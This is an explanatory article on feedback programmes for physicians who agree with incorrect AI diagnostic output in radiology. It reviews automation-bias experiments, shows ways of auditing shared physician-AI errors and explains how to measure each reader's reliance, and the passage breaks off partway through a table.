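# Feedback programmes for physicians who agree with incorrect AI diagnostic output

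## How physicians come to agree with a wrong AI result

Many physicians now read X-rays, mammograms and other medical images with an AI system's output beside the image, a practice called AI-assisted reading. Depending on the product, the output may be an outline around a suspicious region, a score for that region, or a proposed diagnostic category. The physician looks at both the image and the output and decides what to report. AI-assisted reading appeals partly because physicians and software are expected to make different mistakes, so that the physician will dismiss the software's false alarms and the software will point to findings the physician overlooked. In *Developing, Purchasing, Implementing and Monitoring AI Tools in Radiology*, five radiology societies write that recent studies question this expectation.

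When a radiologist and the software make the same error, there is no disagreement to prompt a second look. The radiologist signs the report, and the error is discovered only if later evidence contradicts it, as when a cancer causes symptoms a year after the radiologist reported a mammogram as normal.

A physician who agrees with a wrong AI output was not necessarily misled by it. In an experiment at the University of Nottingham, ten experienced screening readers twice read the mammogram of a woman who did not have cancer, as three years of follow-up confirmed. They first read it without AI, and six of them marked a region for recall, meaning that they wanted the woman back for further tests, according to AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography*. Some weeks later, they read it with outlines drawn by a commercial AI system. The system had outlined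 a region on each of two views of the left breast, with a suspicion score of 35%, and one on the right breast, with a score of 10%. This time two readers marked a region for recall, in agreement with the incorrect output.

Automation bias is the tendency to accept an automated recommendation without weighing the evidence against it. Aviation researchers described it first, and others later documented it among clinicians who use decision support (Sánchez, 2026, *Augmentation or erosion?*). Over-reliance occurs when a physician accepts wrong AI advice in a particular case. Under-reliance occurs when a physician rejects correct AI advice; the radiology societies call the tendency behind it algorithmic aversion. A shared error is a case in which the physician's final reading and the AI output are wrong in the same way, whatever the cause. A department can establish a shared error from the report,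 the stored AI output and a reference standard, which is the evidence that decides what the correct reading was (biopsy, follow-up or an expert panel). To establish over-reliance, it also needs to know what the physician thought before seeing the advice.

### Three routes to a shared error

A physician may read an image correctly and then switch to the AI's wrong answer. For example, a radiologist records a mammogram as suspicious, then opens the AI output, sees a benign category, and changes the report to match. A biopsy later shows cancer. The independent first read, recorded before the AI output appeared, is the evidence of the switch. To give useful feedback, a reviewer can put the two readings side by side and ask the radiologist what on the image justified giving up the first one. Across many cases, a department can also calculate relative self-reliance, the share of correct first reads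 that a reader keeps when the AI's advice is wrong.

The reason for a switch also affects which feedback would help. In *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on BI-RADS Classification and Diagnostic Confidence*, radiology residents explained why they had changed a category after seeing AI output. Their answers were split fairly evenly among an overlooked finding that the AI had highlighted, greater trust in the AI than in their own first judgement, and other or unclear reasons. A resident who rechecked the image and misjudged a highlighted spot needs help with that kind of spot, while one who deferred to the AI needs to see how the software performs on similar cases.

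In other cases, the physician and the AI made the same error independently. For example, the physician mistook a cancer for normal tissue, and the software also left it unmarked. Ordinary teaching about the image, such as the sign the physician overlooked or the normal structure that resembles disease, is more useful here than feedback about weighing AI advice, because the physician never had a correct reading to defend. The AI output may still have made the physician more confident. When the residents changed only their stated confidence and not the category, their main reason was trust in the AI, and the study gives passive reassurance as a possible explanation. A physician who doubted the first read might have checked the image again or asked a colleague if the software had not agreed.

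Often the physician makes no independent first read because the AI output is on the screen from the start. The record then shows only that the physician's reading matched the output. The physician may have abandoned a correct impression within seconds, never formed one, or been about to make the same mistake alone. Asking the physician afterwards is unlikely to settle it. Pesapane observes in *What should we teach radiology residents now that the algorithm reads too?* that readers notice when they are tired but not when they have automation bias. Feedback on such a case can report the shared error and discuss the image, but it should not accuse the reader of over-reliance. To learn the cause in future cases, the department has to have physicians record a first read before they see the AI output.

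This matching of feedback to route is an inference from what each kind of record contains. It is not the result of a trial.

### How often readers follow wrong output

Experiments can have the same readers judge the same images with and without AI, which is rarely possible in a clinic. *Automation bias in action* (Taib, Partridge and colleagues, 2026), the source of the mammogram described above, did this with ten readers, with a median of 14 years' experience, from the breast screening programme of Britain's National Health Service. The readers first interpreted 60 cases unaided while a camera tracked their eyes. Six weeks later they read the same cases with prompts from Lunit's commercial system, which outlined any region it scored at 10 or more on a scale of 0 to 100. The researchers had chosen the cases so that the software was often wrong. It had missed 14 of the 40 cancers and marked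 14 of the 20 normal mammograms.

On the 14 cancers that the software had missed, the readers' median sensitivity, the share of cancers they detected, fell from 71% unaided to 39% with AI. The software made these errors without any alteration by the researchers. Taken at face value, the medians mean that readers missed about 29% of these cancers when working alone and about 61% with the software, so roughly half of the shared errors in the second round would have been expected anyway. No one could tell which half from the second-round readings alone, and a clinic that shows AI output from the start has only such readings.

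The result for false alarms was the opposite. On the 14 normal mammograms with wrong prompts, median specificity (the share of normal cases that readers correctly did not recall) rose from 21% without AI to 39% with the prompts in view. Experienced readers may take a low score as a sign that a region is harmless, and many regions on a normal mammogram will have low scores. Or readers may have been less inclined to recall anyone in the second round, which would lower sensitivity and raise specificity together. All ten readers viewed the mammograms without AI first, so the design does not fully separate the effect of the prompts from the effect of a second viewing.

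The eye-tracking results suggest that the readers searched differently when the AI was wrong. On the cancers without a correct prompt, they made 0.44 fixations (pauses of the gaze on one spot) per second, compared with 0.47 unaided. On the normal mammograms with false prompts, each fixation lasted 0.54 seconds, compared with 0.56 unaided. Correct AI output did not alter their gaze in this way. Hall (2026), in *Mammogram Interpretation and AI Automation Bias*, quotes Taib's group as attributing the missed cancers to "reduced search effort and fewer pauses". That may be right, but the changes in gaze, about 6% and 4%, seem too small to explain a drop of 32 percentage points in sensitivity by themselves. Readers also look differently at a breast they have already judged normal, so the altered gaze could be a result of the decision as much as a cause.

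The second large experiment of 2026 separated physicians who saw the AI output first from those who switched. Filippo Pesapane of the European Institute of Oncology in Milan and his colleagues published it in *European Radiology* as *Evaluating cognitive biases in AI-assisted mammography interpretation*; the figures here are from AuntMinnieEurope's *AI can mislead radiologists*. Six breast radiologists, two at each of three levels of experience, read 200 mammograms in three sessions at least a month apart, once unaided, once with AI, and once with AI plus heatmaps that coloured the areas most important to the software's result. The AI proposed a category resembling those of BI-RADS, the standard scale for grading breast findings. Without telling the radiologists, the researchers shifted 30% of these proposals by one category, an error small enough to be plausible.

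When radiologists saw the altered proposal before making their own decision, they followed it in 65 of 180 readings (36.1%). When they saw it after a first read, they revised a correct judgement towards the wrong proposal in 61 of 180 (33.9%). Six radiologists each read 60 altered cases, making 360 readings. Each group of 180 is half of them, so the second group must include any readings in which the first read was already wrong. The rate of switching among correct first reads may therefore be somewhat higher than 33.9%.

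Pesapane gives residents the common advice to form their reading before they open the AI output, and calls this the cheapest protection available. In his own experiment, the gap between the two orders was four readings out of 180. The two measures are not quite the same, since a reader who saw the output first might have reached the wrong category without it, but so small a gap is weak evidence that reading first prevents many shared errors. A more certain benefit of reading first is that it leaves a record, which lets the department tell whether a reader switched to the AI's answer or would have made the error alone.

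With ordinary AI output, the least experienced readers followed wrong proposals in 41.7% of the AI-first readings, compared with 30.0% for the most experienced. Each group had only two readers, so these figures are weak evidence about the effect of experience in general.

*Automation Bias in Mammography* (Dratsch and colleagues, 2023), an older and larger study, found a similar gradient. Dratsch and colleagues gave 27 radiologists 50 mammograms with BI-RADS categories from a purported AI system. The first ten suggestions were all correct, which gave the system credibility, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Sánchez reports that inexperienced readers chose the correct category in 79.7% of cases with a correct suggestion and 19.8% of cases with a wrong one. For very experienced readers, the figures were 82.3% and 45.5%. Because these figures compare wrong suggestions with correct ones rather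 than with no suggestions, part of each gap may come from the help readers got from correct suggestions.

Errors in the Milan study fell by about half with heatmaps, to 17.8% when the AI came first and 17.2% when it came after a first read. The heatmap session was the last of the three, so familiarity with the cases may have contributed. Marking a place on the image can help a physician check a claim, but it can also make a false claim more convincing. The Radiological Society of North America's *Incorrect AI Advice Influences Diagnostic Decisions* (2024) describes an earlier experiment in which 220 physicians, 132 of them radiologists, each judged eight chest X-ray cases with simulated AI advice. Some saw a box around the abnormality, and others saw a typical image of the proposed disease for comparison. When the advice was correct, physicians were right in 92.8% of cases with the box and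 85.3% with the comparison image. When the advice was wrong, they were right in only 23.6% and 26.1%, respectively. The box also led physicians to agree with the advice more quickly, whether or not it was correct.

Knowing that AI can be wrong may not be enough to protect physicians from its errors. Sánchez describes a randomised trial in which 44 physicians, all with 20 hours of training in AI literacy, worked through six written cases with advice from a language model. Those whose advice contained deliberate errors in three of the cases reasoned less accurately than those with unaltered advice. The trial had no untrained group, so it does not show whether the training reduced the harm.

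In another experiment that Sánchez reviews, the same incorrect advice lowered physicians' accuracy by a similar amount whether the researchers attributed it to an AI system or to a human expert. The mammography studies may therefore partly measure how people ordinarily use a second opinion when they are unsure.

### When physicians discount correct output

Evidence from routine screening in Sweden points to the opposite error, rejecting a correct AI result. In the ScreenTrustCAD trial, two radiologists and an AI system from Lunit assessed the mammograms of 54,991 women between April 2021 and June 2022. If any of the three flagged a mammogram, radiologists discussed it and decided whether to recall the woman. Karin Dembrower of the Karolinska Institute and her colleagues reported the outcomes of these discussions in 2025, and AuntMinnie's *Do radiologists trust mammography AI software?* gives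 their figures.

| Who flagged the mammogram | Women recalled after discussion | Recalled women who had cancer |
|---|---|---|
| AI only | 4.6% | 22% |
| One radiologist only | 14.2% | 3.4% |
| Both radiologists, not AI | 57.2% | 2.5% |
| AI and one radiologist | 38.6% | 25% |
| AI and both radiologists | 82.6% | 34.2% |

Radiologists recalled women flagged only by the AI about a third as often as women flagged only by one radiologist, but a far larger share of the recalled women in the AI group had cancer. Multiplying the recall rate by the share of recalled women with cancer gives about 10 cancers found per 1,000 women flagged by the AI alone and about 5 per 1,000 flagged by one radiologist alone. One cancer that only the AI flagged, a 9-millimetre invasive tumour in a 55-year-old woman, had already spread to a lymph node.

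Dembrower's group concluded that radiologists relied less on a flag from the software than on one from a colleague, and that this may reduce the benefit of AI in screening. The group also suggested that cancers detected only by the software may show fainter signs, so radiologists who look again see little to justify a recall. The 22% comes from the women the radiologists recalled, whose AI flags were presumably the most convincing, so it cannot be applied to the women they did not recall. Only follow-up of those women can show how many cancers the discussions missed.

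*Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort* offers a more direct comparison because it accounted for whether the first opinion was correct. When the first opinion was wrong, second readers had about twice the odds of reaching the correct decision if that opinion came from AI rather than a person. They also dismissed a small number of cancers that the AI had correctly marked. Despite this scepticism, final accuracy was lower when AI read first (80.8%) than when a person did (85.0%), largely because the AI raised more false alarms.

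The Swedish and Nottingham results can be reconciled. In both, experienced readers seem willing to overrule a mark on the image. The Nottingham readers were misled by a missing mark, which gives a reader nothing to inspect and reject. The experiments with BI-RADS categories fit this pattern less well, since the software proposed an answer for every case and readers often adopted it. A department therefore cannot assume that a reader who overrules many prompts does not over-rely on the software. The same reader may dismiss correct prompts and also search less carefully when no prompt appears.

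A programme that taught physicians to distrust AI in general would also do harm. In *Influence of AI Decision Support on Radiologists' Performance and Visual Search*, an eye-tracking experiment with 150 mammograms, readers distinguished cancer from normal tissue better with AI than without it. The strongest evidence comes from MASAI, a Swedish trial that randomised more than 105,000 women. Sánchez reports that AI-supported reading found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, against 5.0 with standard double reading, with no increase in cancers diagnosed between screening rounds.

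### What artificial error rates cannot show

The experiments on wrong advice measure the probability that a reader ends up wrong when the AI is wrong. The number of shared errors in a clinic is that probability multiplied by the number of AI errors the clinic meets. The software was wrong on 28 of 60 cases in Nottingham, and the researchers planted errors in 30% of cases in Milan and in 12 of 40 in the 2023 study. Sánchez judges the error rate in the 2023 study to be far higher than that of systems in clinical use.

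In an invented example, a screening population has 8 cancers per 1,000 women, so 10,000 mammograms would contain 80 cancers. If the software left one in five of these unmarked, or 16 cancers, then at the Nottingham medians readers would miss about five of the 16 when working alone and about ten with AI. That is five more missed cancers per 10,000 mammograms. Neither the one-in-five figure nor the medians can be applied to a real clinic, but the example shows how a very large effect in an experiment can amount to a handful of cases a year, each serious and hard to find.

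The conditional probability itself may also be higher or lower in practice than in experiments. Readers who meet an error in every third case may grow suspicious of the software and follow it less than they would at work. Hall quotes an editorial on the Nottingham study in which Paola Clauser of the Medical University of Vienna warns that radiologists used to good performance might overlook a change after a software update. By that argument, readers could follow a larger share of a reliable system's errors than of an unreliable one's. But readers may take less care in an experiment than in a clinic, because their mistakes harm no patient. The Nottingham readers also had little experience of working with AI, and habits may change with months of use.

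Altered output may also put errors on different images from those that software gets wrong in use. When researchers change the AI's category, the error may fall on an image that most readers find easy. Software in use makes mistakes on particular kinds of image, and some of these, such as faint cancers in dense tissue, are likely to be difficult for physicians too. Experiments with planted errors are therefore good for testing whether readers switch to the wrong answer, but they may understate how often physicians and software are independently wrong about the same case.

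## Finding the errors that physician and AI share

The simplest way to audit AI-assisted reading is to review the cases where the report and the software disagree. Northwell Health, a network of 19 hospitals in New York, did this with CT scans for pulmonary embolism, a blood clot in the arteries of the lungs. Radiologists filled in a yes-or-no field for embolism in every report, and language software checked the field against the report's text. When the radiologist and the AI disagreed, an expert decided who was right, and the hospital amended the report if necessary. *Clinical utility study confirms need for strong AI oversight* (Carey, 2024) reports that the two disagreed on 708 of 32,501 scans. The experts sided with the radiologist in 545 cases and with the AI in 163.

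This process left the other 31,793 scans unexamined, along with any shared errors among them. To find those errors, a department needs evidence from a source other than the reader and the AI the reader used.

### Evidence from outside the first reading

The delays and workloads below are rough expectations, not measurements.

| Source | Delay | Work | Shared errors it tends to leave out |
|---|---|---|---|
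| Biopsy and pathology | Days to weeks | Low | Misses, since doctors rarely biopsy what no one noticed |
| Cancers found between screening rounds | Months to two years | Moderate | Cancers that another hospital diagnoses |
| Later imaging | Days to months | Moderate | Errors in patients who have no further scan |
| Second human reader | Hours to weeks | High | Findings that most readers overlook |
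| Incident reports | Unpredictable | Low | Errors without obvious harm |
| Voluntary submission by colleagues | Unpredictable | Low | Errors that no one noticed or wished to submit |
| A different algorithm, run afterwards | Hours to days | Depends on its false alarms | Findings that both algorithms miss |

A benign biopsy can show within days that the physician and the AI both raised a false alarm. Biopsies seldom reveal disease that both missed, because doctors take tissue only after someone suspects disease.

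To find missed cancers, screening programmes can use interval cancers, which doctors diagnose after a normal screening result and before the next scheduled screen. At Johns Hopkins, ten radiologists read 24,427 screening mammograms over seven months with Transpara, a commercial AI system. Ambinder, Paulbeck and colleagues (2026), in *Real-world performance of a Food and Drug Administration–approved artificial intelligence tool*, traced 18 interval cancers among these women. Eight were found as lumps that could be felt, nine on MRI scans of women under extra surveillance, and one by chance on a chest CT. The median delay to diagnosis was 239 days. Transpara had not marked the cancer in 15 of the 18 cases.

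Transpara's overall risk scores were intermediate or elevated for ten of the 18 mammograms, but in seven of those ten the software had marked the wrong part of the breast. A department therefore has to compare locations as well as scores with the outcomes. If it compared only the scores, it would conclude that the AI had caught these seven cancers and that the radiologist had dismissed them.

Some interval cancers were not visible at screening, so neither the reader nor the software made an error. In Bergen, Norway, three radiologists re-examined the screening mammograms of 46 interval cancers. Eight showed an obvious sign of cancer, ten a subtle one and nine a non-specific one, while 19 showed nothing that warranted a recall (Moshina, Larsen and colleagues, 2026, *Missed and true interval cancers on digital breast tomosynthesis screening mammograms*). In a Swiss programme, Subelack, Morant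 and colleagues classed 37 of 119 interval cancers as potentially missed (2025, *Retrospective evaluation of interval breast cancer screening mammograms by radiologists and AI*). The share across the British programme is about 20%, according to *A comparison of tumour characteristics of screen-detected and interval cancers*.

At these proportions, a department would find few cases to study. HealthDay's *AI supported mammography screening noninferior to double reading for interval cancer rate* (2026) reports that women in the MASAI trial whose mammograms were read with AI had 1.55 interval cancers per 1,000. At that rate, a department screening 10,000 women would see about 16 interval cancers. If a fifth were visible in retrospect, it would have about three clear misses to study, and the AI may have marked some of those correctly.

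Later imaging is quicker but depends on which patients return. Goldsmith-Pinkham, Tan and Zentefis (2026), in *Human-AI Collaboration in Radiology*, followed 35,896 patients whose first CT scan for pulmonary embolism was read with AI. Only 3.8% had another such scan within 30 days. The figure was 9.4% when the radiologist had diagnosed a clot and the AI had not, but 3.5% when neither had found one. The patients whose clots both could have missed were therefore the least likely to have the scan that would reveal the error. A clot on the second scan may also have formed since the first.

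Incident reports and voluntary submissions require few resources, and they can bring in cases that no planned search covers, such as one in which a surgeon complains that the findings at operation contradicted the scan. They depend on someone noticing the error and choosing to report it. A rise in submissions may mean colleagues have become more willing to send cases, so a department cannot use the number of submissions as an error rate.

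### Running software over finished reports

Running the same AI again cannot uncover a miss that it shares with the reader. Given the same image and settings, the same version will normally produce the same output, so a nodule it left unmarked the first time will remain unmarked. A second run can still identify reports that contradict the software, including those in which the reader overlooked a correct mark. A newer version or a lower threshold for displaying marks may produce new marks. An algorithm from another vendor is more likely to find the shared miss, although products trained on similar images may miss similar findings.

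Two Dutch hospitals tested software as a second reader of finished chest X-ray reports (Topff, Steltenpool and colleagues, 2024, *Artificial intelligence-assisted double reading of chest radiographs*). One program looked for abnormalities in the image while another extracted the findings from the radiologist's report. The system flagged the case if the image program detected something potentially important that the report did not mention, such as a nodule or a collapsed lung. A radiologist employed by the vendor, Oxipit, then reviewed every flagged case with the report and a heatmap of the suspected abnormality, and kept only misses that could change a patient's care. Finally, a radiologist at the hospital confirmed or rejected each of these.

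| Stage | General hospital | Cancer centre | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| X-rays analysed | 19,637 | 5,467 | 25,104 |
| Flagged by the software | 3,942 | 1,347 | 5,289 |
| Kept by the vendor's radiologist | 28 | 19 | 47 |
| Confirmed by the hospital's radiologist | 21 | 14 | 35 |

The 35 confirmed misses were 25 lung nodules, six small collapses of the lung and four areas of consolidation, where fluid or other material fills the air spaces. The hospital radiologists rejected 12 cases, seven because the finding was not clearly present, three because it was old and unchanged, and two because it did not matter clinically. The vendor's radiologist did not have access to earlier images, which would have shown that the three old findings were unchanged.

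The software flagged about 150 X-rays for every miss that the hospitals confirmed. The process was practical only because the vendor's radiologist spent about three seconds on each flag on average, less than five hours in total. Most flags were obvious software errors or came from loosely worded reports, such as one that mentioned "known extensive disease" without listing each finding. At that speed, the radiologist may have dismissed some real misses, and no one checked the 5,242 rejected flags again.

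A random search would have required far more reading. The confirmed misses amount to 1.4 per 1,000 X-rays, so a second radiologist re-reading 1,000 at random could expect to find one or two. But nobody reviewed the 19,815 X-rays without a flag, which included any abnormality that both the radiologist and the software had overlooked. If the radiologists had already been using the same software while reporting, those would have been their shared misses. The system also did not flag findings that the radiologist had described but misjudged, such as a cancer reported as a harmless nodule.

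Researchers at Duke University built a similar system for CT. Their first study, *Missed Incidental Pulmonary Embolism* (Wildman-Tobriner, Ngo and colleagues, 2021), covered clots visible on scans of the chest, abdomen or pelvis ordered for another reason. The researchers ran image software and report-reading software on one year of these scans, 11,913 in all, and radiologists then judged the results in two steps. The original reports had mentioned 79 clots and missed another 49, so radiologists had overlooked 38% of the known clots. A clot that both the radiologist and the image software missed would probably be missing from both counts.

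The Duke group later used the method to look for suspicious liver lesions at the edge of 2,573 chest CT scans. Health Imaging reported that the software selected 136 scans and radiologists confirmed 13 missed lesions, about one for every ten scans they reviewed. The number of scans radiologists must review to find each missed error depends heavily on the type of finding. *A real-world evaluation of the diagnostic accuracy of radiologists* found that when a British hospital trust used software this way, radiologists confirmed 46% of the flags for emphysema but only 9.2% of those for lung nodules.

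Even a different algorithm would leave most interval cancers on mammograms unflagged. In *Retrospective evaluation of a CE-marked AI system, including 1,017,208 mammography screening examinations*, 38% of interval cancers scored in the software's highest tenth. Another vendor's system had reached 45% on a nearly identical sample. Re-reading the highest-scoring tenth of mammograms would therefore cover fewer than half of these cancers, and the high score may have come from a different part of the breast than the cancer.

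### What to record at the time of reading

To learn how a shared error arose, the department also needs a record made while the physician was reading:

- the AI output as the reader saw it, including the location and score of every mark, with the software version and the threshold for displaying marks
- the time when the output became available and the time when the reader opened it
- the independent first read, if there was one, saved so that the reader cannot change it afterwards
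- the final report, with the time of signing and the name of everyone who contributed to the reading

Some hospitals already have most of this information. For their study of pulmonary embolism, Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues obtained records of whether and when a radiologist opened each AI alert, and when the radiologist opened the scan, began the draft and signed the report. The AI issued alerts only for scans on which it had detected a clot. For other scans, the screen displayed a grey indicator, which a radiologist could see without clicking. Such records therefore can't be used to determine whether a radiologist who missed a clot had first noticed that the AI reported none.

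Timestamps cannot replace a recorded first read either. For the typical radiologist in that study, 99.7% of alerts arrived after the scan was open. The radiologist may have formed an opinion by then, but the log does not contain it.

Gaps in the records are common enough to plan for. Ambinder and colleagues excluded 2,871 of 27,298 mammograms because of missing data. In the embolism study, the researchers had to match 889 combinations of names and identifiers to 843 radiologists before they could follow individuals. A department that plans to give readers their own results should assign each reader one permanent identifier from the start.

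### Deciding what the correct reading was

Reviewers who judge a suspected shared error should not see the AI output or the original report. The AI output may sway them as it swayed the original reader, and radiologists who read a colleague's earlier report tend to repeat its mistakes. Pesapane, Gnocchi and colleagues (2024), in *Errors in Radiology*, call this effect satisfaction of report. In the Dutch study, both reviewers saw the report and the AI's heatmap, so their judgements were not independent of either. The British trust hid the identity of the patient and the original radiologist, but it sent reviewers only cases that the software had flagged, so they could expect to find something. Mixing in correctly read cases, both normal and abnormal, removes that clue.

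Knowing the outcome has a similar effect. Pesapane and colleagues compare it to a children's puzzle in which the hidden figure seems obvious once someone has pointed it out. The Norwegian reviewers knew where each cancer was, which helped them describe the signs accurately but may have made faint signs look more obvious than they were at screening. Moshina and colleagues cite a systematic review in which the proportion of interval cancers classed as missed ranged from 4% to 40%, depending on how the reviewers worked.

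A department can first have reviewers read the image with only the information the original reader had, and mark anything they would act on. A coordinator then compares their marks with the biopsy or the later scan. If most reviewers marked the right place, the department records an error. If they could see the abnormality only after learning where it was, the case may still be useful for teaching, but it is not fair evidence against the original reader.

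One reviewer is not enough to measure a radiologist's error rate reliably when no biopsy or later scan can confirm the diagnosis. Äijö, Elgort and colleagues (2024), in *Improving the Reliability of Peer Review Without a Gold Standard*, simulated the review of 100 radiologists who each graded an abnormality incorrectly in 17% of cases, using reviewers with similar error rates. When every disagreement with a single reviewer counted as the radiologist's error, the measured error rate was typically 9.4 percentage points too high. Reviewers sometimes repeated the radiologist's mistake, which hid a real error, but they more often disagreed with a correct reading, which added a false one.

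In one type of disagreement in the simulation, the original radiologist had reported no abnormality and the reviewer saw one of intermediate severity. The reviewer was right in 60% of these cases, the original radiologist in 34%, and neither in 6%. Taking the majority opinion of three reviewers reduced the typical overstatement to 2.9 points, although results for individual radiologists still varied widely.

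Äijö and colleagues also tested a method that needs fewer reviewers. Three reviewers assess a sample of 300 cases, which a statistical model uses to estimate how often each kind of disagreement is a real error. After that, each case needs only one reviewer. The team, which included staff of the company Covera Health, tested the method only on simulated data, where the typical result was within one point of the true rate. Agreement among real reviewers also depends on the finding. In the Duke study of missed clots, kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance and equals 1 when agreement is perfect, was 0.76 for scans that included the chest and 0.86 for scans of the abdomen and pelvis alone.

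### When only some cases are verified

An error rate can be misleading even if every individual judgement is sound. *Retrospective batch analysis to evaluate the diagnostic accuracy* compared AI output with radiologists' reports for 3,316 CT scans. Two readers, with a third to settle disputes, checked only the scans on which the report and the AI differed, so they could not find embolisms that both had missed. They concluded that 717 patients had a pulmonary embolism. The AI had missed 23 of these, a sensitivity of 96.8%, and the radiologists had missed 60, a sensitivity of 91.6%.

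The 717 embolisms exclude any that both the radiologists and the AI missed. If there were 20 of these, the AI's sensitivity would fall to 94.2% and the radiologists' to 89.1%. A rough minimum can be estimated from the disagreements. The AI missed 3.5% of the 657 embolisms that the radiologists reported. If it missed the same share of those that the radiologists overlooked, there would be about two shared misses in addition to the 60 that only the AI found. The true number is probably higher, because this calculation assumes that the two make their errors independently, which is unlikely when a clot is faint or the reader has seen the AI output.

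To estimate the rate of errors that the reader and the AI share, a department has to review a random sample of the cases in which they agreed. The sample will contain few errors, but it is the only part of the review that represents patients not flagged by a test, a complaint or a second algorithm.

### One invented month

Suppose that a hospital reads 2,000 chest X-rays in a month with an AI system that marks possible lung nodules.

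| Final report | AI output | X-rays |
|---|---|---|
| No nodule | No nodule | 1,800 |
| Nodule | Nodule | 80 |
| Nodule | No nodule | 70 |
| No nodule | Nodule | 50 |

A radiologist promptly checks the 120 disagreements so that patients with a missed nodule get treatment. None of these can be a shared error about whether a nodule was present.

The coordinator then searches the 1,800 X-rays on which the reader and the AI agreed that there was no nodule. An algorithm from another vendor flags 65 of them overnight, and a radiologist checks these immediately for the same reason. Two months later, hospital records show that 90 of the 1,800 patients have had a chest CT, and that six of the CTs revealed a nodule. Five patients, including one with a nodule on CT, were found by both searches, so the two searches cover 150 patients. The coordinator draws a random sample of 150 from the other 1,650.

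The reader and the AI both reported a nodule in 80 patients, 50 of whom have had a CT. The CT confirmed the nodule in 40 and showed none in 10. The coordinator adds these 50 X-rays to the review to look for shared false alarms and to make sure the reviewers see some real nodules.

The review now contains 270 X-rays: 70 from the two searches, 150 from the random sample and 50 with a reported nodule. Two radiologists who did not do the earlier checks each read every image without seeing the AI marks, the report, the reader's name or the CT result, and a third settles their disagreements. At a minute per image, the first two radiologists need nine hours in total.

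The reviewers mark the nodule on three of the six X-rays from patients whose later CT showed one. On the other three it was hidden behind the heart or too small to see, so the department does not count these as errors. The reviewers also confirm a nodule on four of the 65 X-rays that the second algorithm flagged. One of these four was already counted, so the searches have found six shared misses. The random sample contains one more, which a new CT confirms. Among the ten false alarms, the reviewers judge that six shadows were suspicious enough to justify the CT and that four were ordinary anatomy. The department records those four as shared errors too.

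The reviewers also mark 36 of the 40 nodules that CT had confirmed. They would probably overlook a larger share of the nodules that the reader and the AI both missed, since those are likely to be fainter.

The random sample gives a better estimate of the miss rate than the searches alone. One miss in the sample of 150 suggests about 11 among the 1,650 patients outside the searches. Adding the six misses that the searches found makes 17, or 0.9% of all 1,800 X-rays. The six misses alone would give a rate of 0.3% if the department divided them by all 1,800 X-rays, which assumes that there were none outside the searches, or 4% if it divided them by the 150 patients in the searches, which assumes that patients with a CT or a flag are typical. The 0.9% estimate is still very uncertain because the random sample contained only one miss. The 95% confidence interval runs from less than one miss to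 about 60 among the 1,650 patients, so the department should combine the samples from many months before it reports a rate.

Five of the seven shared misses have a recorded independent first read. In two, the reader noted the nodule but deleted the finding after opening the AI output, so the department can discuss over-reliance with that reader. In the other three, the reader had already missed the nodule before seeing the AI output. The remaining two misses have no recorded first read, so the department cannot tell whether the AI made any difference.

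## Measuring how each reader weighs AI advice

A department can learn little from a single shared error about how a physician generally uses the software. It has to compare the physician's independent first read, the AI output and the final reading across many cases, including cases in which the AI was right. Each of the three can be right or wrong, so there are eight possible outcomes for each case.

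Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, recorded all three for 46 physicians working in dermatology. Each physician answered 16 multiple-choice questions, first alone and then with a language model's answer and its cited sources. The questions contained only text, so the results are not evidence about how physicians read scans, but the counting works the same way. The published totals are enough to fill in every row.

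| First answer | AI answer | Final answer | What the physician did | Number |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | Right | Kept a correct answer that the AI shared | 467 |
| Right | Right | Wrong | Gave up a correct answer that the AI shared | 6 |
| Right | Wrong | Right | Kept a correct answer against the AI | 31 |
| Right | Wrong | Wrong | Gave up a correct answer after wrong advice | 17 |
| Wrong | Right | Right | Adopted the AI's correct answer | 110 |
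| Wrong | Right | Wrong | Failed to adopt the AI's correct answer | 61 |
| Wrong | Wrong | Right | Found the correct answer without help | 0 |
| Wrong | Wrong | Wrong | Was wrong before and after the advice | 44 |

### Two measures from four rows

In *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice*, Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues (2023) proposed two measures that use only the four middle rows, where either the physician's first answer or the AI's answer was right, but not both. Relative self-reliance is the share of correct first answers that the physician kept when the AI was wrong, which was 31 out of 48 (64.6%). Relative AI reliance is the share of wrong first answers that the physician replaced with the AI's answer when the AI was right, which was 110 out of 171 (64.3%).

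The two measures need to be read together, because a reader who ignores every AI output has a relative self-reliance of 100% and a relative AI reliance of zero, while a reader who accepts every output has the reverse. If a reader switches to the AI's answer equally often whether the AI is right or wrong, the two measures add up to 100%. A sum above 100% means that the reader switches more often when the AI is right. The physicians in the table switched in 64.3% of the cases where they were wrong and the AI was right, and in 35.4% of the cases where they were right and the AI was wrong, so they had some ability to tell good advice from bad.

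A reader can have high final accuracy without being able to tell right advice from wrong. If the software is wrong in 4% of cases, a reader who accepts everything will never correct it but will still be right in 96%, which may be better than the same reader's unaided work. Mishra, Holstein and colleagues (2026) point out in *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* that a team's accuracy can rise because people follow advice more often or because they distinguish better between right and wrong advice. In their experiment, 240 people judged used-car prices with advice from an AI that combined an assessment of photographs with one of written specifications. People followed the advice more when the display showed that the two assessments agreed, although agreement did not make the advice more likely to be correct.

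Liu (2026), in *Measuring Human Resilience to Unreliable AI Assistance*, reanalysed a dermatology experiment in which participants rarely changed their minds after seeing AI advice. The 223 participants, who had an average of 15.5 years' experience in dermatology, each made 24 judgements, and the AI advice was wrong in five of them. On those five, participants were right 51.0% of the time before the advice and 43.9% after it. Their mean relative self-reliance was 85.1%, well above the figure for the physicians who used the language model. But their mean relative AI reliance was only 10.0%, so they rejected most of the wrong advice because they rejected most advice in general.

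The two figures add up to 95.1%, so on average these participants were no more likely to follow right advice than wrong advice. The shortfall from 100% is too small to interpret. Liu averaged each participant's own ratio, leaving out anyone who had no opportunity to show the behaviour. With five wrong outputs, a typical participant had only two or three correct first answers to keep or abandon. With two such answers, a person's relative self-reliance can only be 0%, 50% or 100%.

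Liu found a clearer trade-off in a similar experiment with 244 people judging art. Participants who did better when the advice was wrong tended to do worse on the 19 cases where it was right (a rank correlation of −0.42). A programme that reported only how often readers resisted wrong advice would reward readers who had stopped using the software.

### What citations did to the two measures

Chanda and colleagues also asked the physicians whether each cited source supported the model's answer. All the answers had citations, so the comparison is between answers with at least one source the physician judged supportive and answers with no such source.

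| Physician's judgement of the sources | Relative AI reliance | Relative self-reliance |
|---|---|---|
| At least one supported the answer | 93 of 121 (76.9%) | 8 of 23 (34.8%) |
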